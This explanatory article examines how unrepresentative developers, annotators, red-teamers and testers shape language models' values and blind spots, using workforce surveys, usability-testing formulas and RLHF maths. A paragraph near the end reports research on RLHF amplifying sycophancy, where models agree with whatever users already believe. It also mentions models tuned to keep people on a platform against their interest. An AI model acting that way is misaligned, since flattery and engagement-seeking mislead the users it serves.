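# How unrepresentative developers, testers and annotators shape AI models' values and blind spots

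## Who builds, tests and labels a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained further to answer people. Its behaviour depends on a fairly small number of people, who choose the text it learns from, write the rules it should follow, judge its answers and try to make it fail before its release. Most of them work for a handful of companies or their contractors. They differ from the people who use the chatbot in where they live, how long they studied and how they expect AI to affect the world.

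That difference could affect a model in two ways. First, it could leave blind spots, which are faults present before release that testers missed or saw but did not count as faults. Second, when a company turns one group's judgments into training data, the model may end up with that group's values. But the training text, a company's instructions to its paid judges, or commercial incentives could outweigh the make-up of any team, and much of the research is an attempt to separate these influences.

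### From raw text to a released product

To build a language model, developers first collect text. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public web archives, licensed and private datasets, Anthropic's own web crawler, printed texts and the output of other AI models. The crawled part includes technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites and mathematics sites, so people who write such material presumably influence the model more than people who rarely write online. The languages include English, Chinese, Basque and Breton, but Anthropic doesn't give the share of any of them.

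After this stage, a model can continue a text in almost any voice. Companies set out how it should behave in a public document called a model specification. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Much of the content is value judgment, often on small matters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model is supposed to help, and first asking the user to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. Many thoughtful people would have decided otherwise. Any OpenAI employee may comment on the document or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and people from research, product, legal, communications and other departments give their views. Outsiders can also send criticism, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but the company has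 final approval.

Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model answers people. The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired annotators, people paid to rate, rank or write model answers. They wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each. Records of which answers people judged better are called preference data. OpenAI used this data to train a reward model, which predicts how much annotators would like an answer, and then adjusted the first model until its answers earned higher scores. The researchers limited the annotators' discretion by writing their instructions and settling edge cases in a shared chat room.

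Employees use a product themselves before its release, a practice called dogfooding. OpenAI's informal "vibe checks" are similar. In *Starting Your Own Dogfooding and Adversarial Testing Programs*, an O'Reilly book chapter on inclusive design, Google staff recommend dogfooding but warn that nobody can assume they know what other people need without asking them. Anthropic states in its training summary that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal-only models, so their habits can also influence how a model behaves.

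Companies also employ red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its faults can be fixed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews six exercises run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (twice) and the DEF CON hacker conference. Some teams were hand-picked specialists in fields such as law, healthcare or national security. Others were crowds from online work platforms or live events, and a few were language models that attacked other language models. Crowdworkers on a time limit kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce, while specialists picked different risks and explored them in more depth. The choice of team therefore affects which risks a company looks for, even apart from the members' backgrounds.

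Once the product has users, the company can run an A/B test, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how they respond. Although the evidence now comes from users, staff still choose what to measure. The InstructGPT paper gives an example of how that choice can go wrong: a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. OpenAI has since committed in its Model Spec not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users.

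### Human ratings, written rules and AI graders

For InstructGPT, human annotators supplied nearly all of the signal about what a good answer looks like. In 2026 they are one source among several. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data, user feedback such as the thumbs-up button, chats from users who allow it, and text from AI models, some of them unreleased. A system card is a developer's description of a new model's training and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that post-training aims for behaviour in line with the values in the constitution. It also states that hired workers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model.

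Anthropic gives no proportions for any of this, and OpenAI deliberately leaves the exact training recipe out of the Model Spec. Readers therefore cannot tell from these documents whether human annotators supply half of the training signal or a fiftieth.

Automation has presumably gone furthest in the areas where it matters least who the human judge is. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to show their working on hard calculations. OpenAI reports that newer models don't need this rule because they learn the habit through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success. A computer can check the answer to a calculation, but OpenAI's staff argue that the same method does not work for values, because intelligence alone cannot tell a model which trade-offs to make when people disagree.

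Testing has also shifted towards AI graders. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models in-house, including an automated audit of behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that most of an earlier system card was Claude evaluating Claude. An AI grader still reflects the choices of the people who wrote its rules and whose ratings helped train it, but they may not be the people who used to do the grading. If written rules and AI graders are taking over work from annotators, influence over a model's values is passing from a large contract workforce to the far fewer employees who draft the rules, and the make-up of that group matters more than it did in 2022.

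### The annotators and red-teamers of 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Roughly half of the respondents were men. About 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian and 32% as White. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the 17% who were American were only three people.

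OpenAI's selection process may be a better guide to its annotators' outlook than their nationalities. OpenAI gave candidates a screening test and preferred those whose judgments about sensitive text and answer quality matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. For legal reasons the company could not select by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech for. An annotator in Manila and an annotator in Tirana who both pass such a test probably think more alike than two people picked at random from those cities. Some evidence suggests the screening did not matter much. A second set of annotators, hired without the test, also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. But they came from the same vendors, and GPT-3's answers were easy to improve on, so the two groups could agree on this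 comparison and still disagree about a contested answer.

Anthropic published comparable figures for its red-teamers the same year. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 115 of them filled in a demographic survey. Women made up 52% of respondents. The White share was 79% in the paper's text and nearly 82% in its table, close to the census figure of 75.8%. Three respondents were Asian and one was Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and 66% held at least a college degree, compared with 33% of the country.

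The uneven division of the work matters more than these percentages, because about 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The researchers also chose not to define "harmful". They showed each red-teamer two replies at every turn, asked which was more harmful, and used the choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. So a few dozen prolific workers largely decided both where to look for faults and what counted as one. Nobody can say whether they resembled the 115 people who answered the survey, because it was anonymous and Ganguli and colleagues could not link anyone's background to their attacks.

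### Representative of whom?

OpenAI's researchers wrote, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", that they were aligning their model to the annotators, to themselves as writers of the instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used. They never claimed that the annotators represented humanity, and they said that the customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. OpenAI had admitted those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

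Whether a group is representative depends on which population it is meant to represent. To represent a product's users, it must match them in the traits that matter. It could instead represent the public, including people who have never used a chatbot, or the people most affected by a given answer, such as members of the ethnic group that a joke is about, whether or not they use the product. An A/B test is run on a product's users, so it represents them almost automatically but leaves out everyone else.

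Anthropic's red team had roughly the same share of White members as the US public, but only one of the 115 red-teamers surveyed was Hispanic. If the model produced a slur against Hispanic people, the group most affected would have little part in judging whether the answer was harmful and how badly. Matching the census more closely would help in this case but not in general, because a group that makes up 2% of the country would have only two members on a perfectly representative panel of 100.

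*STAR* (2024), a study of red-teaming on a proprietary model, involved 225 red-teamers and 286 annotators and arbitrators. When the task was to make the model break a rule about a particular demographic group, the researchers assigned the conversation to annotators from that group. Such a panel represents the people most affected, but not the general public. OpenAI's researchers had similarly argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that a model's annotators should include members of the groups it will affect. By their account, their own annotators came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

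### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic now discloses less than it did in 2022. The section on crowd workers in its September 2026 system card is one paragraph. In it, the company names the workers' tasks and commits to using platforms that pay fairly and keep workplaces safe, but doesn't give the workers' number, countries or demographics. In its training summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also doesn't identify the people whose preferences make up its preference data.

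Companies face little pressure to disclose more. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting on red-teaming, and the EU's form covers sources of data but not who the annotators were. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review from Trinity College Dublin, examines 80 summaries based on this form and describes many problems with vague or missing answers.

Labour organisations have tried to fill part of the gap. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity produced *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, which supply annotators' labour to companies such as Google. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter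 relied on public assistance. Their median time with their current employer was one year.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. Participation was voluntary, and the introduction told workers that the results would support efforts to build worker power, so people with a grievance had more reason to answer. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results, so it covers more than language-model annotation. No census of this workforce exists to weight the answers against, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

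The three surveys compare as follows. Respondents to the OpenAI and union surveys could belong to more than one ethnic category.

| Group | Answered | Women | White | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI annotators, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 19 | 44% | 32% | 11% | 16% | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian |
| Anthropic red-teamers, in Ganguli and colleagues | 115 | 52% | 82% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
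| US data workers, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 | 52% | 80% | 8% | 10% | 9%, with Pacific Islanders |

The two American groups are fairly similar and OpenAI's differs from both, which suggests that much of a group's make-up depends on where the company recruits. The American groups do differ on disability, which 34% of the union survey's respondents reported, compared with fewer than one in ten of Anthropic's red-teamers. Interviewees said that remote work with flexible hours suits people who cannot hold a conventional job, though how the union recruited its respondents could also explain some of the gap.

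Working conditions may affect ratings as much as background does. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A hurried annotator from an under-represented group may have no chance to draw on that background.

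A survey of Americans also covers only one end of the supply chain. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, draws on conversations about Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. It describes these regions as crucial to AI development but absent from policy debate about workers' welfare. Half of OpenAI's annotators in 2022 were Southeast Asian, so GIZ's description fits the group better than the American survey does.

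### What AI experts expect

Demographics are only a rough guide to what the people who design AI think, and surveys give more direct evidence. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from the second half of 2024. One covered 5,410 US adults from a random national panel, and the other covered 1,013 US-based experts whom Pew found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

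Experts were more optimistic about AI than the public. Among experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. The public was more likely to expect major harm to humans (35% against 20%), and 57% of the public worried a lot about AI weakening the connection between people, compared with 37% of experts. This last difference matters for testing, because testers who don't worry about users withdrawing from other people have less reason to check whether a chatbot encourages it.

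Male experts were also more optimistic about AI than female experts. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Similarly, 68% of the men and 42% of the women expected it to be good for schools, and 58% of the men and 30% of the women thought they would one day trust it with important decisions. The gap was smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect on the country.

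Hiring more women would close only part of the gap with the public. A panel split evenly between these male and female experts would be about 50% positive, still about three times the public's figure, and female experts were three times as optimistic as women in general. People who work in AI, or choose to, tend to share a worldview that balancing the sexes would not remove.

On other questions, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Exactly 55% of each were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. Similar majorities wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives and worried more about too little regulation than too much. Only about one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections. Experts, too, suspect that AI designers consider some people's views more than others'. 75% thought designers take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, while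 44% thought the same of women's.

Pew's experts were people who had presented or published at conferences and chose to reply, not a sample of laboratory staff. Pew left their answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. Too few Black or Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately. The closest evidence on company employees is Pew's comparison by workplace, in which 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. OpenAI lists the Model Spec's contributors by department, which is a poor guide to their beliefs.

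## Why a narrow group of testers misses failures

Before a company fixes a failure, a tester has to encounter it, recognise it as a failure and report it, and someone with authority over the product has to act on the report. If the team is narrow, the process can break down at any of these four steps.

A chatbot might give wrong advice about sick pay when people mix English and Tagalog in one message, as many people in the Philippines do. Testers who write only standard English never see the fault. A tester who doesn't speak Tagalog but pastes in a few phrases gets a fluent answer and moves on. A Filipino engineer on the team may notice the error, switch to English out of habit and never mention it. If she does report it, a manager who has never met anyone who writes this way may decide it can wait.

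In a laboratory test of ordinary software, an observer watches for problems, so the user doesn't have to report them. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) therefore gives only two conditions for finding a problem: the user has to experience it, and the experimenter has to realise that the user did. Dogfooding usually involves no observer, so employees have to recognise faults and write them up themselves, in between doing their own jobs.

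### How many testers find how much

Nielsen and Landauer wanted to predict how many problems a test would turn up. Let λ be the chance that one tester finds a given problem, so that the tester misses it with probability 1 − λ. If the testers don't influence each other, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − λ)^n. The share of problems that at least one of them finds is then, on average:

share found = 1 − (1 − λ)^n

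They fitted this curve to data from 11 interfaces, five tried out by users and six inspected for faults by evaluators. On average, λ was 0.31. At that value, five testers would miss about 16% of the problems (0.69^5).

The chance that one tester finds a given problem varies widely, from 0.12 for a large office package to 0.58 for one group of evaluators inspecting a banking service. Five testers would find only 47% of the problems at the lower value and 99% at the higher one.

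The banking service is Nielsen and Landauer's most useful case here, because three different groups inspected the same design. λ was 0.21 for people with no training in usability, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. All three groups were looking at the same faults, so the difference presumably lies mostly in recognition, the second of the four steps. The groups differed in expertise, which a demographic survey of the evaluators would not have revealed. Nielsen and Landauer thought that λ would also depend on whether test users resemble the real ones, but they did not measure this.

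### The dispute over five users

The formula became a famous rule of thumb. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) argued that a company with money for fifteen testers should run three rounds of five and fix the design between rounds. He recommended five for mostly economic reasons, not because five users would find every problem. In the 1993 paper, the ratio of benefit to cost for a medium-large project peaked at about three test users, although adding users was still worth the cost up to the fifteenth.

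Many people used it that way anyway. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) looked at 50 publications from 2001 to 2009 that cited the original paper. Of these, 31 simply adopted the rule and 19 criticised it. Among the 11 from outside the study of human–computer interaction, in fields such as healthcare and car engineering, nine adopted it.

The first prominent challenge came from Spool and Schroeder in 2001. Borsci and colleagues report that the pair tested four websites with 49 people and needed considerably more than five to find 85% of the problems. The pair's firm also had 18 people shop for CDs in an online music store. *Eight is Not Enough*, by Perfetti, reports that the first five shoppers found 35% of the problems and that each additional shopper ran into more than five new ones. The 18 sessions uncovered 247 problems, and the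 firm estimated that the site had over 600. Perfetti's explanation is that no two shoppers wanted the same product or approached the site in the same way, whereas earlier studies had set people narrow tasks in office software. A chatbot is much more like the music store, since its users can ask it for anything.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, showed that the share of problems a five-user test finds can vary widely depending on which five people take part. She tested 60 users and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. A company that tests only one set of five can't tell whether that set found nearly all the problems or only about half.

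Borsci and colleagues point out that other researchers can't re-analyse Faulkner's data, although the US Food and Drug Administration relied on her study in draft guidance on testing medical devices. Researchers can also only count problems that somebody found, so "95% of the problems" normally means 95% of those that the whole pool of testers found. If all 60 testers were alike in some respect, the list would leave out any failure that only affects people who differ from them in that respect, and the test would look just as thorough.

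MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* qualifies the rule, explaining that five users find about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, given the same tasks and the same kind of user. The formula gives five testers a 23% chance of finding a problem that affects 5% of users.

### What a single average leaves out

Using one λ for every problem makes a test look more thorough than it is. If half of a product's problems are obvious, with λ = 0.60, and the other half are nearly invisible, with λ = 0.02, the average is again 0.31, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84% of them. In fact they find 99% of the obvious problems and about 10% of the nearly invisible ones, or 54% overall, so most of the problems they miss are nearly invisible ones.

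Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they argued that a single curve would still work because the rates of independent random processes add up. However, the combined rate gives the total number of sightings, including repeat sightings of the same fault. When some faults are easier to find than others, the number of different faults found is always lower than the average chance of finding one would predict. Their curves did fit the data closely over the first fifteen or so testers, so this matters less for planning a small test than for working out what remains afterwards.

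The chance of running into a problem can also vary between groups of people. Nielsen wrote in his article that the formula holds only for comparable users who use a site in similar ways, a caveat that the popular version of his rule dropped. For a site with two distinct groups of users, such as children and parents, he advised testing three or four people from each group. For a site with more groups, he advised testing three from each.

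In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* (2004), Law and Hvannberg looked for this effect in real data. They tested an online exchange for teaching materials in four language versions and analysed data from 17 users: three English speakers, seven German, four Icelandic and three Slovenian. Excluding translation errors, the users encountered 88 problems, 41 of which affected only one person. The average English-speaking user found 40% of the problems on the English group's list but only 8% of those on the pooled list. Nine of the 23 severe problems appeared in only one language group.

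These figures fit the idea that different groups meet different failures, but they don't establish it. In a group of three, at least one member must have found each problem on the group's list, so the average detection rate can't fall below 33%, and 40% is not far above that. After a standard correction for small samples, the rate is 13% for the English group and 9% for everyone together. Five of the nine severe problems were each found by only one person, so they had to fall within a single group whatever the cause. Law and Hvannberg warn that small groups exaggerate the effect, and that other groups could have found the "unique" problems with more participants.

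The evidence is firmer for the second step, in which two evaluators extracted the problems from videotapes and transcripts. Their first attempts agreed so poorly that they had to work through some of the data together before continuing. When they repeated the exercise two months later, each found new problems and missed some they had found before. They also disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with their own earlier judgment. Since two trained people watching the same tape can disagree about what counts as a problem, one tester's failure to report a problem is poor evidence that there isn't one.

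### Whom to recruit

A worked example shows how much a team's make-up can matter. Suppose 10% of a product's users belong to a group in which one member in five encounters a certain failure during a test, and nobody outside the group ever does. Assume for now that everyone who encounters the failure recognises and reports it.

If a company draws testers at random from its users, each tester has a 10% chance of belonging to the group and then a 20% chance of meeting the failure, so λ = 0.02. A hundred testers catch the failure with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If the company recruits from a pool in which only 1% of people belong to the group, λ drops to 0.002 and a hundred testers catch the failure with probability 18%. If it recruits ten people from the group, λ is 0.2 and the probability is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

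| Testers | Share drawn from the group | Chance that at least one meets the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10%, as among users | 87% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% |
| Any number | None | 0% |

Ten people from the right group therefore do slightly better than a hundred who mirror the users. The company with the 1% pool could make up for its bias by hiring about a thousand testers, but the company with no members of the group can't, because any testers it added would also have no chance of finding the failure.

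So a team that represents the users is not necessarily the best team for finding failures. Userfocus' *myth of the representative sample* makes the same case to practitioners, arguing that representative samples lower the chance of finding problems that affect few people. Nielsen's advice to take a fixed number from each group, whatever its size, follows the same logic, but the three people he suggests would catch the failure in this example only 49% of the time.

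Targeted recruitment, however, requires knowing whom to target, and ten testers from the wrong group would miss the problem. A random sample of a hundred users has some chance of including people from any reasonably large group, even one that nobody at the company has thought of. A narrow team presumably overlooks more of these groups. It probably makes sense to spend part of the budget on groups the company already has reason to worry about and the rest on a broad sample. The relevant groups may also differ in what they are trying to do rather than in demographics, like the purchasing agents and sales staff who used the same system in Nielsen's second example.

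Neither approach helps much with very rare failures. If a failure affects one user in 10,000, a hundred randomly chosen testers have about a 1% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 testers. Even a perfectly representative team of ordinary size would probably not encounter the rare mental-health crises that occur among chatbot users.

All of these figures depend on the testers being independent. If the ten recruits worked through the same script and either all met the failure or all missed it, the chance of finding it would fall from 89% to 20%, the same as with one tester. Real testers fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, since colleagues pick up each other's habits and try the same prompts, and engineers with similar training tend to make the same errors. This correlation seems to have been small in the studies that Nielsen and Landauer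 used, but the people in those studies mostly worked separately in a laboratory.

The later steps reduce the chances further. If members of the group recognise and report the failure only half the times they meet it, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and ten of them have a 65% chance of getting it onto the company's list. More testers can make up for this, because each one is another chance to catch and report the failure, but they can't make up for a refusal at the fourth step. Someone usually decides only once whether to act on a given failure, and if there is a 50% chance that they decide to act, the chance of a repair can't exceed 50% however many testers there are.

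### Designers who take themselves as the typical user

Designers form some picture of who will use a product before anyone tests it. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich discussed how they do this in *User Representations* (1995). Some methods are explicit, such as surveys and tests with users. Others are implicit, the best known being the "I-methodology", in which designers treat their own preferences and skills as representative of future users'.

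The standard case study is De Digitale Stad, or the Digital City, an online community that opened in Amsterdam in January 1994 with a subsidy from the city council. Its founders wanted to bring everybody onto the internet, including people who had never used a computer. They offered free email accounts, replaced technical terms with city ones (users sent email from the "post office"), and put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home. In a survey that April, only 9% of users were women, and most users were young and highly educated.

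In *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* (1999), Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn interviewed the people who created the Digital City. The main programmer had enjoyed discovering the internet by trial and error, so he wanted users to discover things too. The program opened without a help menu, and the commands differed between its parts. The manual's writer said he had taught himself the system and then written down what he had learned. When the interviewer asked what users had wanted, the programmer laughed and explained that nobody had built the system because people wanted it.

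None of these people meant to exclude anyone. A woman founded and led the project, and four women and about fifteen men developed the idea of the city together. Rommes and colleagues nevertheless found that the mixed team paid no extra attention to women as users. The founder had no particular interest in women's issues, and she recruited people who were already interested in computers. The team's shared fascination with the technology seems to have mattered more than its sex ratio.

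The later history of the Digital City is one of the few documented cases of failures lost at the third and fourth steps. The organisers knew about the 9% and did not treat it as urgent. *Gendered User-Representations* (Rommes, 2000) describes how they redesigned the interface within a year. Residents complained that they had to switch programs to talk to one another, which bothered women more because they contacted other residents more often. The complaints had no effect. The designers said they were too busy to carry out residents' ideas, so residents would have to do the programming themselves. Four residents joined the design team on those terms, all of them male hackers. The new graphical version needed a fast modem and a colour monitor, but the women in the city generally had older equipment than the men. Policy documents still described the project as a success, based on the number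 of users.

It is hard to say how much the design contributed to the 9%. Men owned most of the computers in the Netherlands at the time, so even an excellent interface would have drawn more men than women. In the residents' survey, women on the whole also rated the first interface as easier to use than men did, which is some evidence against the idea that it put women off. But the survey reached only women who had joined, so it missed those who gave up at the first menu.

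*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) compares the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that people used through a television and a phone line. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, New Topia's makers also aimed at everybody and did little testing before the launch. Wider testing afterwards showed that it appealed mainly to young single men without computers. This happened even though the company had a financial reason to attract other customers, which makes it harder to blame the problem on the amateurism of a volunteer project. Oudshoorn and her co-authors see the aim of designing for everybody as part of the problem, because designers with that aim never have to state which skills they expect users to have.

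The I-methodology costs nothing and works well when designers resemble the users. A programmer who tests a coding assistant belongs to its target group and has a high λ for the failures that matter to that group, but a low λ for the ways a chatbot might mislead a pensioner about a tax form. Dogfooding has the same strengths and weaknesses.

### The narrow samples behind user research

Designers who want to look beyond themselves can turn to published research on how people use technology, but the participants in that research are a narrow group too. Psychologists use the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are often outliers compared with the rest of humanity. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined all 2,768 papers with human participants published from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer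 interaction. Western samples produced 73% of the findings but represent less than 12% of the world's population, and more than half of the world's countries had no participants. Only a third of the papers described participants' education, and in those about 70% of participants had been to college.

Gaps in reporting may matter as much as the bias. Only 39% of the papers gave detailed information about participants' country, and Linxen and colleagues found that authors rarely included it when readers could assume the sample was American. A designer in Jakarta who reads such a paper can't easily tell whether the finding applies to her customers.

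Reliance on Western research settings and data varies across neighbouring fields. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on how people interact with robots, found that 75% of studies were run in Western countries. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) found that 37% of papers at a social media research conference between 2018 and 2022 used only Western data. It gives higher figures for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction (76%), and FAccT, a conference on the fairness of computer systems (84%), although one might have expected fairness researchers to be the most concerned about the issue. The social media figure may be lower largely because researchers can collect posts from another country without recruiting anyone there.

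Researchers seem to draw on narrow groups more out of convenience than from any belief about who matters. In *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), a study of researchers who track people's eye movements, one researcher described the participants as "Mostly students volunteering because we know them." Another assumed that all humans are very similar in basic perception and cognition. That may well be true of how eyes follow a moving dot, but it is much less likely to be true of how people read a warning or decide whether to trust a machine. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of studies that use virtual and augmented reality to test social robots, found that students were still the largest source of participants. About 70% of the researchers whose backgrounds the reviewers could classify came from technical fields.

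These counts cover academic papers, and companies run many tests they never publish, so the counts can't show how narrow any company's own testing is. They also group samples by country, and a Western sample can still include people of very different ages, incomes and abilities.

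## How annotators' preferences become a model's behaviour

Annotators influence a model more directly than testers do. Post-training uses every comparison an annotator makes to adjust the model's behaviour slightly, whereas a tester's report changes the model only if somebody acts on it. A modest change in who the annotators are can reverse the model's usual answer to a question that divides people, but it has almost no effect on questions where most people agree.

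### From comparisons to scores

The standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model learns its scores for two answers, A and B, by using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is:

p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

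Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. With two answers and plenty of data the fit is exact, and rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is zero if half the annotators prefer A, 0.32 if 58% do, and 2.20 if 90% do.

The reward model has no information about who made each choice. If 58% of choices favour one answer, the annotators may all find the two answers nearly equal, or they may be split into two camps that disagree strongly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual reading of the formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true judgment.

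### From scores to answers

Post-training then changes the model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The number β sets the size of that penalty. Suppose the model gives A with probability q₀ before training and q afterwards, and otherwise gives B. Training looks for the q that maximises:

q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B) − β·[q·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

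The part in square brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals q₀ and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best q:

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With any number of answers, the trained model gives each one in proportion to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β is 1, it ends up giving A exactly as often as annotators prefer it. If β is 0.1 instead, its odds of giving A are the annotators' odds of preferring A raised to the tenth power.

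Suppose now that 70% of group 1 prefers A, but only 10% of group 2 does. If group 1 supplies 80% of the annotators, the overall share preferring A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If each group supplies half the annotators, the share is 0.40. The table shows how often the model gives A after training, if it gave A half the time before.

| Group 1's share of annotators | Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.5 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
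|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 58% | 66% | 96% |
| 70% | 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 60% | 46% | 46% | 42% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

Between the first row and the last, the annotators' overall preference for A falls by 18 percentage points, although nobody in either group has changed their mind. At β = 0.1, the model goes from nearly always giving A to almost never giving it. When annotators are split almost evenly, each percentage-point change in their overall preference changes how often the model gives A by about 1/β points, or ten points here.

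The make-up of the pool matters much less when most people in both groups prefer the same answer. If 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 prefer A, a model trained on any mixture of their preferences gives A more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

The formula describes the result of training that runs to completion. Developers can stop earlier, which weakens the effect. Real prompts also have an enormous number of possible answers, so most of the reward model's scores must be estimated from comparisons of other answers. The table therefore shows the direction and possible size of the effect, but it is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

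Training can also amplify biases that every group shares. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines models' tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes. It proves that if annotators on average favour agreeable answers, the reward model will too, provided the formula can describe their preferences exactly. Further training can then strengthen the tendency. If people of all backgrounds like to hear that they are right, a more varied pool of annotators won't remove this bias.

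### Preference collapse and the starting point

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that makes a model practically ignore a minority's preferences. In its simplest example, 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% the other. If training doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, the best-scoring model gives the majority's answer every time. With a penalty of β = 0.1, a 70% majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer more than 99% of the time.

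They also show that even a perfectly accurate reward model won't make the trained model match the annotators' preferences if the starting model strongly favoured one answer. In the example with equal groups, 60% of annotators prefer B. If the starting model gives A 99% of the time, the trained model still gives A 98.5% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives A 63% of the time, so the annotators have more influence, but the model still usually gives the answer most of them rejected. A developer who raises β to avoid amplifying the annotators' majority therefore preserves more of whatever the model learned from its training text.

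Xiao and colleagues found that two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, usually gave one of two randomly generated answers a much higher probability than the other, even before preference training. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer text's probability is the product of more word probabilities, which makes that exact wording less likely. If so, the finding is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that almost never produces one particular long answer may still express the same opinion in other words.

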